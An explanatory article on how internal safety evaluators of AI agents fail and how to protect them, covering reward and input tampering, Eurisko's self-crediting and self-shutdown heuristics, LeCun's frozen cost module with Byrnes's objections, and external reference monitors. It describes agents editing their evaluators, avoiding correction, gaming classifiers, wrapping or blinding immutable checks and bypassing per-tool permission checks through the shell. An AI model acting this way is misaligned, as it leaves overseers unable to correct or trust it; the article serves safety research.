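# Tamper-resistance and reliability of internal safety evaluators in AI systems

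## What a safety evaluator is and the ways it can fail

Many AI systems have an evaluator, the part that scores outcomes or actions against the system's goals. A chess program scores board positions, and a system that learns by trial and error receives a score after each action and adjusts its behavior to raise that score. A safety evaluator also has to flag prohibited actions and outcomes, including prohibited states of the world or of the system itself. It protects people only if its judgments are correct and nothing can change them undetected.

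A robot that carries parcels around a warehouse might have an evaluator that adds one point for each parcel that reaches the loading bay and subtracts 1,000 points if the robot enters the packing area while people are working there. The robot compares possible routes by the score each would earn. The designers chose a penalty so large that no realistic number of deliveries in a shift could make up for one entry.

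Reliability is how often the evaluator's verdict matches what its designers intended, including on unfamiliar cases. If the robot's evaluator recognizes people by their high-visibility vests, it will fail when a visitor walks in without one. Tamper-resistance is how hard it is to change the evaluator, its inputs or its verdicts without authorization. If the number 1,000 is stored in a text file on the computer that also plans the routes, tamper-resistance is low. Work on one property does little for the other. For example, more test footage would improve the vest detector but wouldn't protect the text file.

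Ideally, an evaluator is both reliable and hard to alter. A reliable evaluator that is easy to alter works until somebody edits the file, and the robot may then run for weeks under rules nobody approved. An evaluator whose detector misses visitors without vests is unreliable. If it is easy to alter, a supervisor who sees a near miss can have it repaired that afternoon, but a careless colleague could just as easily make it worse. If nobody can alter it, the robot will keep missing those visitors for as long as it runs.

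The locked, faulty evaluator can therefore be the worst of the four, particularly when the system itself does the locking. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks by mistake, and the agent gets the correction if it passes the user's square. An agent that judges the future by its current settings, and foresees that a correction would change what it does later, avoids the user and delivers rocks. Its evaluator stays unaltered, so the error remains. The ranking depends on circumstances, however. Openness to repair is useful only if people notice the error and most of those who can reach the settings are people who should. Where errors are rare and intruders are common, the locked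 evaluator may still be the better choice.

### The evaluator as a function

Much of the research on this subject uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent takes actions and tries to maximize a numerical reward. A reward function calculates that number from a state or action. A hand-written evaluator is a reward function that people write as code or logic, as with the robot's one point and 1,000 points. A learned evaluator, like the vest detector, is trained on examples or human judgments. When a learned evaluator supplies the reward during training, researchers call it a reward model. Developers often use reward models because good reward functions are hard to write from scratch. But learned evaluators are harder to inspect, because training sets their internal numbers and no person chose them individually. An engineer can read a hand-written penalty in a second.

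Both kinds of evaluator can be written as R(S; θ). S is the state, meaning where the robot, the parcels and the people are. θ (theta) is the evaluator's settings, which include the point values, the boundary of the packing area and, for a learned evaluator, the numbers produced by training. R is the procedure that combines S and θ into a reward. A shift with 40 deliveries and one prohibited entry earns 40 − 1,000 = −960. If the penalty in θ were changed to zero, the same shift would earn 40.

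Everitt and colleagues separate the settings in force at time t, θₜ, from the settings that would express the intended task, θ⋆. The agent receives R(Sₜ; θₜ), while its designers wanted R(Sₜ; θ⋆). The two can differ without any tampering if the designers got θ wrong. Real evaluators also have no access to S. The warehouse computer has only camera images and scanner readings, an observation O that is supposed to track the state, so it actually computes R(O; θ).

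### Tampering and gaming

Evaluator tampering changes θ, the code of R or the recorded output. For example, the robot replaces 1,000 with zero or writes extra deliveries into the log. It might not need a login. Everitt and colleagues point to a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of in-game moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

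In input tampering, the agent falsifies what the evaluator observes without changing the evaluator itself. For example, the robot parks a tall pallet in front of the camera that covers the packing area, and the evaluator applies the right rule to an image with nobody in it. A robot also changes its own camera's view every time it turns, so a definition of tampering has to allow for ordinary changes in input. According to Everitt and colleagues, tampering begins when the agent pushes the relation between the observation and the facts that matter beyond the range of variation the designers intended.

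Feedback tampering targets the people or data from which an evaluator learns. Suppose staff label video clips each week and the developers retrain the detector on them. A robot that passes close to people only in aisles without recording cameras keeps near misses out of the training data, and the next version of θ will be worse at recognizing them. The robot could also avoid the service dock where technicians install corrections. Everitt and colleagues group feedback tampering with direct changes to the reward function because both corrupt θ. The two require different defenses, because a lock on the settings file stops the robot from editing it but doesn't stop bad labels from arriving through the authorized update.

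Gaming does not alter the evaluator or falsify its inputs. If the score counts parcels scanned at the loading bay, the robot can carry one parcel out and back in all day and collect a point each time. The scanner works, the settings are the ones the designers chose, and the parcel did arrive, but the designers rewarded the wrong thing. Tamper-resistance would not help, and the remedy is a more reliable evaluator.

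The literature uses these terms loosely. "Wireheading" is named after 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. It sometimes covers only evaluator tampering and sometimes input tampering too. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for any manipulation of the measurement process and treats it as a subset of "reward hacking". As an example of ordinary reward hacking, the paper describes a robotic gripper that places itself between a camera and an object so that the object appears grasped. By Everitt and colleagues' test, this could equally be input tampering, which they describe as a special variety of gaming.

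A recent case also falls between gaming and input tampering. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better programs by having a language model rewrite them and a scoring function grade the results. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user recounts a run in which the system created a new class of list and "updated the meaning of length". This resembles gaming because the candidate program was allowed to define its own classes, but it also resembles input tampering because the scorer was then working from a false length. Locking the scoring function would not have prevented it, but measuring length with code that the candidate program could not redefine probably would have.

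### Eurisko

The best-known early failures come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived in 1976 to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. As Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored each concept and heuristic as a record with labeled slots. The Worth slot held a rating from 0 to 1,000 of how useful the item had proved. The evaluator worked as intended when Eurisko designed fleets for the science-fiction war game Traveller. Eurisko lowered the Worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armor to make them harmless. But heuristics could create, revise and delete other heuristics, and they had full access to Eurisko's code, including the evaluator.

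One of the first heuristics the program produced, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not at first see why, but closer monitoring showed that whenever a conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a report based partly on interviews with Lenat, describes the rule inserting its name into the "My Creator" slots of the most valuable new concepts. Later writers call it the "parasite" rule. In the terms used here, it is closest to input tampering, since H59 falsified the records on which its own rating depended. Lenat found this kind of tampering very hard to prevent because the rules could edit any safeguard he wrote. He settled on a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

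The other failure is evaluator tampering. Lenat would leave the program running overnight and often find in the morning that it had shut itself down. It had revised its own rules of judgment to value making no errors as highly as making productive discoveries, and by that standard doing nothing for the rest of the night was a success. The remedy was again a part the program could not change, this time a heuristic that forbade such shutdowns. The account is in Lenat's own words, but it comes from a quotation in *Re: Human minds on Windows(?)* (1999), a mailing-list post. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, credits it to the 1983 paper, which does not contain it. The paper does describe a similar incident, in which Eurisko produced a heuristic saying that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, that heuristic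 was one of the first it deleted.

This could happen without a plan because Eurisko generated variants and favored those with high scores, so it favored a rule that raised its own score whether or not the rule discovered anything. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) interprets the program as an early attempt at an evaluator that extends itself, in which some heuristics captured the criterion that scored them. The anecdotes are old and rest on Lenat's word, but the design is back in use. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) audited five current systems that rewrite the code around their own models and found tampering in 18% to 85% of iterations, depending on the system.

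Eurisko also exploited rules it had no power to change. In Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and staffed them with 101, so the first hit left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat was content with such loopholes because the aim was to win the tournament, and the program's fleets won in both 1981 and 1982. Exploiting loopholes like these would have been a defect in a program meant to design real warships.

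Lenat himself was another evaluator, and Eurisko could not edit him. He went through the results each morning, after about 12 hours of machine time, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the 1981 victory and the program with 40%. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), citing a 1987 assessment by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, likewise holds that Eurisko's practical success depended heavily on its user. The protected code was thus only part of the remedy, because a person who knew what a good result looked like also checked the output after every overnight run.

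### Who does the altering

Eurisko altered its own evaluator. More capable agents might do so to increase their reward. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent built to maximize the reward it receives can have a reason to change θ. An outside attacker may have other reasons to change it. In the warehouse, the attacker could be an intruder, or a shift manager who uses a borrowed password to lower the penalty from 1,000 to 10 and meet a delivery target. The two threats can also combine. Yampolskiy expects that a superintelligent system might get past a lock with the help of a third party.

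Ordinary further training can change an evaluator's verdicts even if no one tampers with it. Suppose the robot's predictive model gives the evaluator a pair of numbers estimating whether the packing area is occupied. At first, (0.9, 0.1) means a 90% chance that people are there. Engineers then retrain the model, and it now expresses the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The evaluator's code is unchanged, so it reads this as only a 10% chance that people are there. Everitt and colleagues use such a reversal to show how a fixed reward function can begin to encourage the opposite behavior. The engineers authorized the training but not the new verdict, and checking that the evaluator's file is intact would not reveal the problem.

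Researchers disagree about how to make an evaluator both accurate and hard to alter. Some would build it into the agent and freeze it so that later learning cannot change it. Others would put it where the agent cannot reach it, as Lenat did with his meta-level, and have it check the agent's actions from there. Others take a more theoretical approach and want agents that have no reason to tamper. They draw on a 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes as showing that self-modification is harmless when the agent judges possible futures by its current goals. Still others expect every evaluator to be wrong somewhere, so they want authorized people to be able to correct it without the system resisting.

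## The case for a fixed evaluator built into the agent

The best-known proposal for freezing an evaluator inside the agent comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and the founder and chair of AMI Labs. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that predicts the consequences of possible actions and chooses those with the lowest total cost. Part of that cost comes from a module that training cannot change. In *World Models*, an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun still presents the complete design as a long-term aim but gives more prominence to guardrails, the cost terms that penalize unsafe plans.

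A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The warehouse robot that lost 1,000 points for entering the packing area would instead incur a cost of 1,000, and it would look for the plan with the lowest total cost rather than the highest total reward.

### The parts of the agent

The 2022 design has these parts:

| Part | What it does | Fixed or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns sensor readings into a compact description of the current state | Learned |
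| World model | Predicts the state that would follow from a proposed action | Learned |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions and searches for cheaper ones; can also act directly from a trained policy | Designers choose the search method; the policy is learned |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores how bad a state is at that moment | Fixed |
| Critic | Predicts the intrinsic cost of later states | Learned |
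| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Contents change constantly |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other parts to the task, including the weight on each cost | Has to learn; LeCun leaves the method open |

The intrinsic cost is the evaluator. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for overloaded joints, dangerous heat and a low battery, which he compares to pain and hunger. Other terms would reward curiosity, the company of people and their praise, and make their pain unpleasant to the agent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds the violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints, which is closest to a prohibited state. The cost of a state s is a weighted sum:

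C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each IC is an intrinsic term, and each TC ("trainable cost") is a term from the critic. Training cannot alter the IC terms, but the configurator sets the weights u and v so that the agent can pursue different subgoals at different times. LeCun recommends keeping adjustments to the intrinsic terms simple, because complex ones could make the basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control. Even a simple adjustment could switch off a guardrail by setting its weight close to zero, so a working version would need a minimum weight for safety terms.

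The critic learns from experience. Suppose the robot turned into aisle 4 at 10:00, and thirty seconds later the intrinsic cost was 60. If the critic had predicted 20 from the 10:00 state, its squared error was (60 − 20)² = 1,600, and training moves its next prediction closer to 60. The agent can then estimate the intrinsic cost of entering aisle 4 without simulating the full thirty seconds.

Only the IC terms are frozen, and they have no direct access to the warehouse. They score perception's description of it or the future states the world model predicts. A fixed rule about people therefore depends on learned modules to represent people correctly.

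### Planning as a search

The agent plans in a loop:

1. Perception turns the sensor readings into a description of the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action.
4. The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until it settles on a cheap one.
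6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and then plans again from what it now observes.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

Engineers have long used this method, model-predictive control, to control machines. LeCun's version learns its world model and part of its cost. He also makes every module differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would raise or lower the total cost, then adjust all the actions to reduce it. For choices that don't vary smoothly, such as left or right, the actor can search a tree of options instead.

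In the 2026 lecture, a task cost T applies to the final state and guardrail costs G apply to the predicted states along the way. For a plan of N steps, the agent minimizes

T(s_N) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_N)

Suppose the robot is 30 meters from the loading bay and compares three plans of three steps each. The task cost is the number of meters left when the plan ends. The guardrail cost of each state is 100 times the estimated probability that the robot is within a meter of a person.

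| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail costs, steps 1 to 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the packing area | 0 | 0 + 60 + 10 | 70 |
| Take the outer aisle | 8 | 0 + 2 + 0 | 10 |
| Wait | 30 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 30 |

If the robot minimized only task cost, it would cut through the packing area. With the guardrail, it takes the outer aisle, even though that leaves it 8 meters short. Nobody had to program the detour or show the robot an example of one.

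The choice depends on both the weight and the predictions. If the configurator lowered the weight from 100 to 10, the total would be 7 for the packing area and 8.2 for the outer aisle, and the robot would drive among the workers. If perception instead missed a visitor without a high-visibility vest, and the estimated probabilities in the packing area fell from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.02 and 0.01, the total for that plan would drop from 70 to 3, and the robot would again take the shortcut.

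To deal with uncertainty, LeCun would have the world model predict several possible futures and have the agent penalize plans whose costs vary widely among them. This would discourage the shortcut if the visitor appeared in some of those futures, but not if the model left the visitor out of all of them.

Longer tasks need planning at several levels. In the lecture's example, a traveler in a New York office wants to get to Paris. The upper level plans how to reduce the distance to Paris and sets the lower level a subgoal of reaching the airport. The lower level plans how to get to the street and find a taxi. LeCun places guardrail costs at both levels, so a plan has to satisfy them both as an itinerary and as a series of movements.

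### Why build the evaluator in

The strongest argument for this design is that the safety check is part of the decision. LeCun contrasts agents that plan with agents that map a situation straight to an action, such as, in his view, those based on large language models. Agents of the second kind have to learn safe behavior from training examples. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes a weakness of this approach, which is that developers can fine-tune a model on common questions, but there is always a long tail of prompts that the training set did not cover. He is talking about wrong answers, but safety training has the same gap, since a refusal learned from examples may not extend to a request unlike any of them. A planning agent with a built-in evaluator adds a guardrail cost to the total for every plan, however unfamiliar the situation. The contrast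 is not absolute, though. LeCun acknowledges in the interview that some systems now generate many candidate outputs and use a separate network to pick the best, which he regards as a primitive form of search.

He therefore expects such agents to be safe by construction. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compared the problem to aircraft safety, which careful engineering and regulation brought under control. According to 金融界's Chinese news report *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that recent security incidents involving AI agents had mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk.

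The guarantee has a gap, however, because the agent does not always plan. Planning is slow and the world model can handle only one task at a time, so the 2022 design lets the agent train a fast policy to imitate the results of its planning. The fast policy acts without consulting the world model or the cost module. It stays within the guardrails only as well as it has learned to imitate plans that stayed within them, so its safety depends on training examples after all. A designer could close the gap by checking every fast action against the guardrails before the agent takes it, but this would slow the agent down.

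LeCun also argues that specifying an objective is easier than specifying a behavior. A programmed behavior can fail when conditions change, whereas an agent with an objective can find another way to meet it. In the warehouse, a rule such as "turn left at aisle 4" stops working when someone blocks the aisle with a pallet. A penalty for coming close to people still applies, and the planner searches for a new route.

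Freezing the intrinsic cost is meant to prevent drift. If it were trained along with the rest of the system, it could come to assign a low cost to harmful states, and the planner would then seek them out. LeCun concludes that the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and to outside modification. That would stop the shift manager with the borrowed password from changing the guardrail, but it would also stop a technician who had found a mistake in it from fixing it.

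LeCun models this design on animals. He compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear and reward, and the critic to parts of the prefrontal cortex that predict reward. An animal learns how to satisfy the drives evolution gave it, but doesn't choose them. Crest Africa reported that LeCun describes hard-wired objectives and guardrails as the AI equivalent of instincts. His examples include broad drives, such as empathy and submission to humans, and specific rules, such as "don't run people over". Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes him as predicting that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

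*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an online commentary on the 2022 paper, adds that people could check the agent's plan for catastrophic states before it acts, because the agent writes out the plan as a series of predicted states. This would require people to be able to read the world model's internal descriptions. The commentary also warns that if developers train all the modules together, the world model or the configurator could start to make decisions of its own, and the plan would no longer explain what the agent does.

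### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give such agents safe motivations, accepts that the architecture might lead to powerful AI but objects to what goes into the intrinsic cost. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that LeCun gives only a few vague sentences to this module, on which the agent's behavior depends, and that following them would probably produce an agent indifferent to human welfare.

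Some of the proposed drives would work against human control. Suppose the robot's evaluator penalizes a low battery, and the robot predicts that staff may not recharge it. The robot can lower its expected penalty by persuading them to do so or, more effectively, by securing a power supply that nobody can cut off. Pain and curiosity have the same effect, because people might hurt the robot or give it nothing new to do. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals have similar reasons to gain resources, stay running and keep their goals from being changed.

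Byrnes thinks that removing hunger, pain and curiosity from the list would not solve the problem. An agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Treating the agent well would not solve the problem either, because people often return kindness but have social drives that the agent would lack. Byrnes compares the agent to a sociopath, who also feels hunger, pain and curiosity but cooperates only as long as cooperating benefits them.

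LeCun also proposes social drives, but Byrnes replies that nobody knows what code would produce them. Human kindness shows that some mechanism exists, and Byrnes guesses that the brain's counterpart to the intrinsic cost would fill hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand. Social drives might also depend on growing up with a human body in a human community, which developers could hardly reproduce.

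To show what could go wrong, Byrnes fills in the missing details. In his version, developers record video from the robot's cameras and pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether it is in their company, whether they are experiencing joy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether someone is in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted combination of the ratings, with pain counting against the total. The developers then freeze the network and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

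This evaluator is hard to alter, but the planner searches for anything the evaluator rates highly. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin until they deliriously thank it. The frames would show company, joy and praise, and no pain. The agent might also find that films of happy people improve its score, start editing its own, and discover odd textures that score better than any real person. In this report's terms, drugging people is gaming, since the ratings never captured what the developers wanted, while using the textures is closer to input tampering.

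This is worse than ordinary error because the planner's search favors the classifier's mistakes. A classifier that is wrong about one image in 10,000 may do well on images that turn up by chance, but a planner that compares millions of possible futures will favor the rare ones to which the classifier wrongly gives a low cost. Researchers have also measured this effect in learned reward models. LeCun's design even gives the actor the gradient of the cost, which is the information attackers commonly use to construct images that fool a classifier. The critic has a similar weakness because it learned from situations the agent has already met, and a planner that can invent new technology will consider situations nothing like them. If the critic underestimates the cost of one of those situations, the plan that leads to it will look like a clever solution.

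These are thought experiments, and they depend on Byrnes's guess at what LeCun has in mind. They are most persuasive for broad drives such as empathy, for which human ratings are the only available definition. A guardrail against running people over is narrower, and engineers can test it against measured distances. But it still needs a detector that recognizes people, and a planner optimized to complete its task would benefit from any case the detector misses.

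### Replies to the objections

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the agent's internal description of the scene rather than raw video. The 2022 paper supports this reading. A classifier trained on such descriptions might be harder to fool with textures, because a good description discards irrelevant detail. Byrnes agreed that this could reduce the classifier's errors on unfamiliar scenes but saw no reason it would eliminate them. Using descriptions could also make labeling harder. If a person is physically comfortable but distressed, the description may reflect whichever aspect the agent is attending to, and the labelers would have to work out which. Byrnes added that the descriptions keep changing as the perception module learns, while the classifier stays frozen.

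Another participant suggested training additional networks to translate the internal descriptions into readable text. Labelers could then judge the text, although they would have to trust the translation.

A related suggestion was to start from a model that has already learned from large amounts of unlabeled video. Its internal representations would capture much about faces and body language, so a simple classifier could learn to identify human feelings from them with a modest number of labeled examples. Byrnes did not object and called this standard practice. It would probably make the classifier more accurate on ordinary scenes, leaving fewer errors for the planner to find. But it would not stop the planner from searching for the remaining errors, and it leaves open whether visible happiness is the right thing to measure.

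Other replies therefore proposed that the classifier would do better to predict instead how people today would judge an outcome if they were fully informed and not manipulated. Such people would presumably reject the heroin scenario, even though the patients in it give thanks. Byrnes conceded that it is easy to improve on the ideas in LeCun's paper, but he didn't think any known version gave strong reason to trust the result. When a participant pointed out that GPT-4 already seemed able to reason about morality in line with human values, Byrnes answered that he knew of no way to turn that ability into an intrinsic cost function.

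One commenter questioned the distinction between fixed and learned parts, arguing that an immutable module is one that learns very slowly, because engineers revise it between versions of the system. If the world model also changed slowly, the classifiers and the people overseeing them could keep up. The commenter thought the world model might have to stay nearly constant for five years at a time. This would address the mismatch between a frozen evaluator and changing descriptions, but it would sacrifice much of the rapid learning that LeCun's architecture is supposed to provide. Byrnes saw a similar trade-off in his own idea of penalizing plans unlike anything in the training data, because the obvious ways of doing so would also keep the agent from making discoveries.

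The discussion also raised the objection that an agent could bypass an immutable module. With physical access to its own hardware, the agent could leave the module intact and wrap it in another that changes its output. It could also arrange never to observe the harm it causes, so that the module receives no sign of harm and the intrinsic cost stays low. Immutability prevents neither, so a remedy would also have to protect the sensors, the memory and the path from the evaluator to the planner.

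### Weaker and stronger systems

These objections may matter less for less capable agents. Yampolskiy thinks that hiding, encrypting or hard-wiring the reward function will probably work in early systems and in any system below human intelligence. Like LeCun, he appeals to biology. Animals cannot rewrite their own drives, and some regions of the human genome have barely changed over evolutionary time, which suggests that evolution protects critical parts of a design.

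The same analogy also shows the limits of protection, because a hard-wired drive need not determine what an intelligent animal does. Evolution tied pleasure to reproduction, but people separated the two with contraception. They also take drugs that trigger the brain's reward system directly. Neither required editing a gene. According to Yampolskiy, people can also choose goals at the level of ideas, which may be why they adapt so well to new surroundings.

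Yampolskiy expects locking a superintelligent system's reward function to backfire. He argues that a system without access to its own reward function may be less capable than an unrestricted one. This objection has less force against LeCun's agent, which cannot rewrite its intrinsic cost but can freely use its output and gradient. Yampolskiy also argues that the system is likely to defeat the lock, alone or with outside help. LeCun's agent is vulnerable to this because it plans by predicting the consequences of actions, and it could plan to interfere with its own hardware in the same way. An intrinsic cost term could penalize such interference, but it would have to recognize every form of it.

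The last reason is that a system may try to influence its designers by any means it has if it discovers that they deliberately limited its access. Yampolskiy presents these reasons as predictions, not findings, and does not say how capable a system must be before they apply. They imply that a fixed evaluator could pass every test in a warehouse robot and still fail in a much more capable successor.

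## The case for an evaluator the agent cannot reach

An evaluator built into an agent shares hardware, memory and power with the planner it must restrain. Security engineers try to avoid this. They assume that any program may be faulty or under an attacker's control, so they put the check in a separate component that the program cannot change. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*. They argue that anything able to influence an agent can also reach a control inside the agent's process, whereas an external control works whether or not the agent has an incentive to accept it.

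A separate checker usually takes over only part of the evaluator's job, blocking prohibited actions and leaving the agent to score the permitted ones. The warehouse robot would still plan its own routes and count its own deliveries, but a device between the planner and the motors would block any command to enter the packing area while people were there. If the robot falsified its delivery count, its score would rise, but the device would still block those commands.

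### The reference monitor

The idea goes back to around 1970, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defenses kept outsiders away from the machine but didn't stop legitimate users from writing programs that took control of the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user or program may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". An AI agent that can run commands is in much the same position as Anderson's malicious user, because it already has an account and can write programs.

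One of Anderson's three requirements is that the monitor must be tamper-proof, since a monitor that its users can change protects nothing. For an agent that acts through tools, this rules out running the monitor in the agent's own process or giving the agent write access to the monitor's settings. Many current products do not meet this requirement. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs in the same process as the agents it governs. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that rules written in an agent's prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements.

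Every access must also go through the monitor. Anderson adds that if designers suspend the monitor for some program, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and verifiable. Checking every access is hard with an AI agent because it often has several ways to produce the same effect. Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that access checks applied only to individual tools, so a file change that the editing tool blocked could still be made through the command line. To meet Anderson's requirement, the check would have to cover the whole process, including sub-agents and any programs that a tool starts.

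Finally, the monitor must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Anderson's example of a failure was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each program to its own memory but suspended most of this checking while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. A large language model, with billions of numbers set by training, is much further from meeting this requirement, but a small core of rules can meet it. *Agenra* (2026), an authorization system for agents, checks tool calls with code written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove that functions are correct.

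Operating systems developed such protections over five decades, while agents gained the corresponding abilities in about three years. Li and colleagues listed 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each one in today's agents. They found 11 intact and 65 missing, most of which were protections.

### One action from request to log

Dobrin and Chmiel's design, adapted to the warehouse robot, would handle a single action like this:

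1. The planner sends the checker a request to drive to the loading bay through the packing area. It has no other connection to the motors.
2. The checker runs as a separate process with its own memory. It confirms who sent the request and applies the rules, one of which forbids entering the packing area while a sensor reports people there.
3. The checker returns a signed decision. The decision expires quickly and works only once, so nobody can reuse an old approval.
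4. The motor controller verifies the signature and moves the robot only if the decision is "allow". It treats an error, a missing answer or an invalid signature as a refusal.
5. The checker records each approved action in a signed log that the robot cannot edit.

Engineers call the rule in step 4 failing closed. Dobrin and Chmiel extend it to the whole system, so the agent will not start if it cannot reach the checker and stops taking consequential actions if it loses contact for too long. Disabling the checker therefore disables the agent, but a fault in the checker also stops all the work, even when every pending request is harmless.

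The log covers a different failure, in which an attacker takes over the checker and makes it approve everything. Steps 1 to 4 would still appear to work. Dobrin and Chmiel therefore require a second signature on the log, made with a key that the operator keeps outside the checker. An outside auditor can work out from the rules and the request what each decision should have been, then compare it with the recorded one. The audit would not stop the first bad approval, but it would make a series of them hard to hide.

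### Keeping altered files from loading

Process isolation protects a checker while it is running, but somebody could change the files that store its program and rules before the next restart. The shift manager who wanted to lower the penalty from 1,000 to 10 would need only brief access to the rule file. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses digital signatures and a protected startup sequence to prevent such changes.

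To sign a rule file f, the people responsible for the rules first compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. A chip in a USB key then signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the chip. The result is the signature s. Before loading the file, the checker uses the matching public key to test whether

verify(s, public key) = hash(f)

Changing 1,000 to 10 changes the right-hand side but not the left, so the file does not load. The manager cannot produce a new signature without the private key. The checker also examines an update's version number, which can keep an old file with a valid signature from replacing a newer one.

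The checker's own program needs the same protection, and so does the operating system that performs the test. Measured boot extends the chain down to the hardware. Each stage of startup hashes the next stage before handing over control, and a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, stores the hashes. In the *Governable AI* design, each stage also needs a valid signature to run.

Wang and colleagues tested the protections on Linux. After they altered the checker's program, the system blocked it from running and logged an invalid signature. It also blocked access to an altered rule file and logged an invalid hash. They then had a process pose as a malicious AI and try to open the port that controls the machinery. The operating system had reserved that port for the checker and denied the request. These tests show that the necessary parts already exist, but they demonstrated standard Linux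 features and did not include attacks by a determined opponent. The design also assumes that the AI cannot physically interfere with the hardware.

Unlike LeCun's frozen cost, signed rules can be corrected and signed again when a technician finds a mistake. The organization can require several signatures for a change, so that no manager can make one alone.

The paper includes a formal proof that every command reaching the machine will be acceptable. The proof's cryptographic steps establish that the checker is running the signed program with the signed rules. To conclude that the commands will be acceptable, the proof assumes that people have written rules good enough to cover the foreseeable risks.

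### Simplex and the Therac-25

Refusing a command is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. The *Governable AI* checker can therefore replace a forbidden command with a safe one or send it back for another attempt. Wang and colleagues tested the second option by having GPT-4o-mini plan routes on small maps. Alone, it succeeded on 90% of 3×3 maps, 70% of 5×5 maps and 10% of 7×7 maps. When the checker rejected each step that left the road and let the model try again, the model succeeded every time. This is evidence about reliability more than tamper-resistance, because the model was making mistakes rather than trying to defeat the checker.

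Control engineers have an older solution, the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A complex controller, which may include a neural network, normally runs the machine. Engineers verify a simpler controller and a switch that monitors the machine's state. The switch gives control to the simpler controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller can't recover. Similarly, the Boeing 777's normal flight controller should stay within the limits that a simpler secondary controller can handle.

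Suppose the robot's simple controller only brakes. At a speed v of 2 meters per second and a deceleration a of 1 meter per second squared, the robot needs v²/2a = 4/2 = 2 meters to stop. If the switch checks the distance ten times a second, the robot travels another 0.2 meters between checks, so the switch must apply the brakes once a person standing ahead is less than 2.2 meters away. Engineers can verify this calculation and the brakes without understanding the planner, though they still have to trust the distance sensor.

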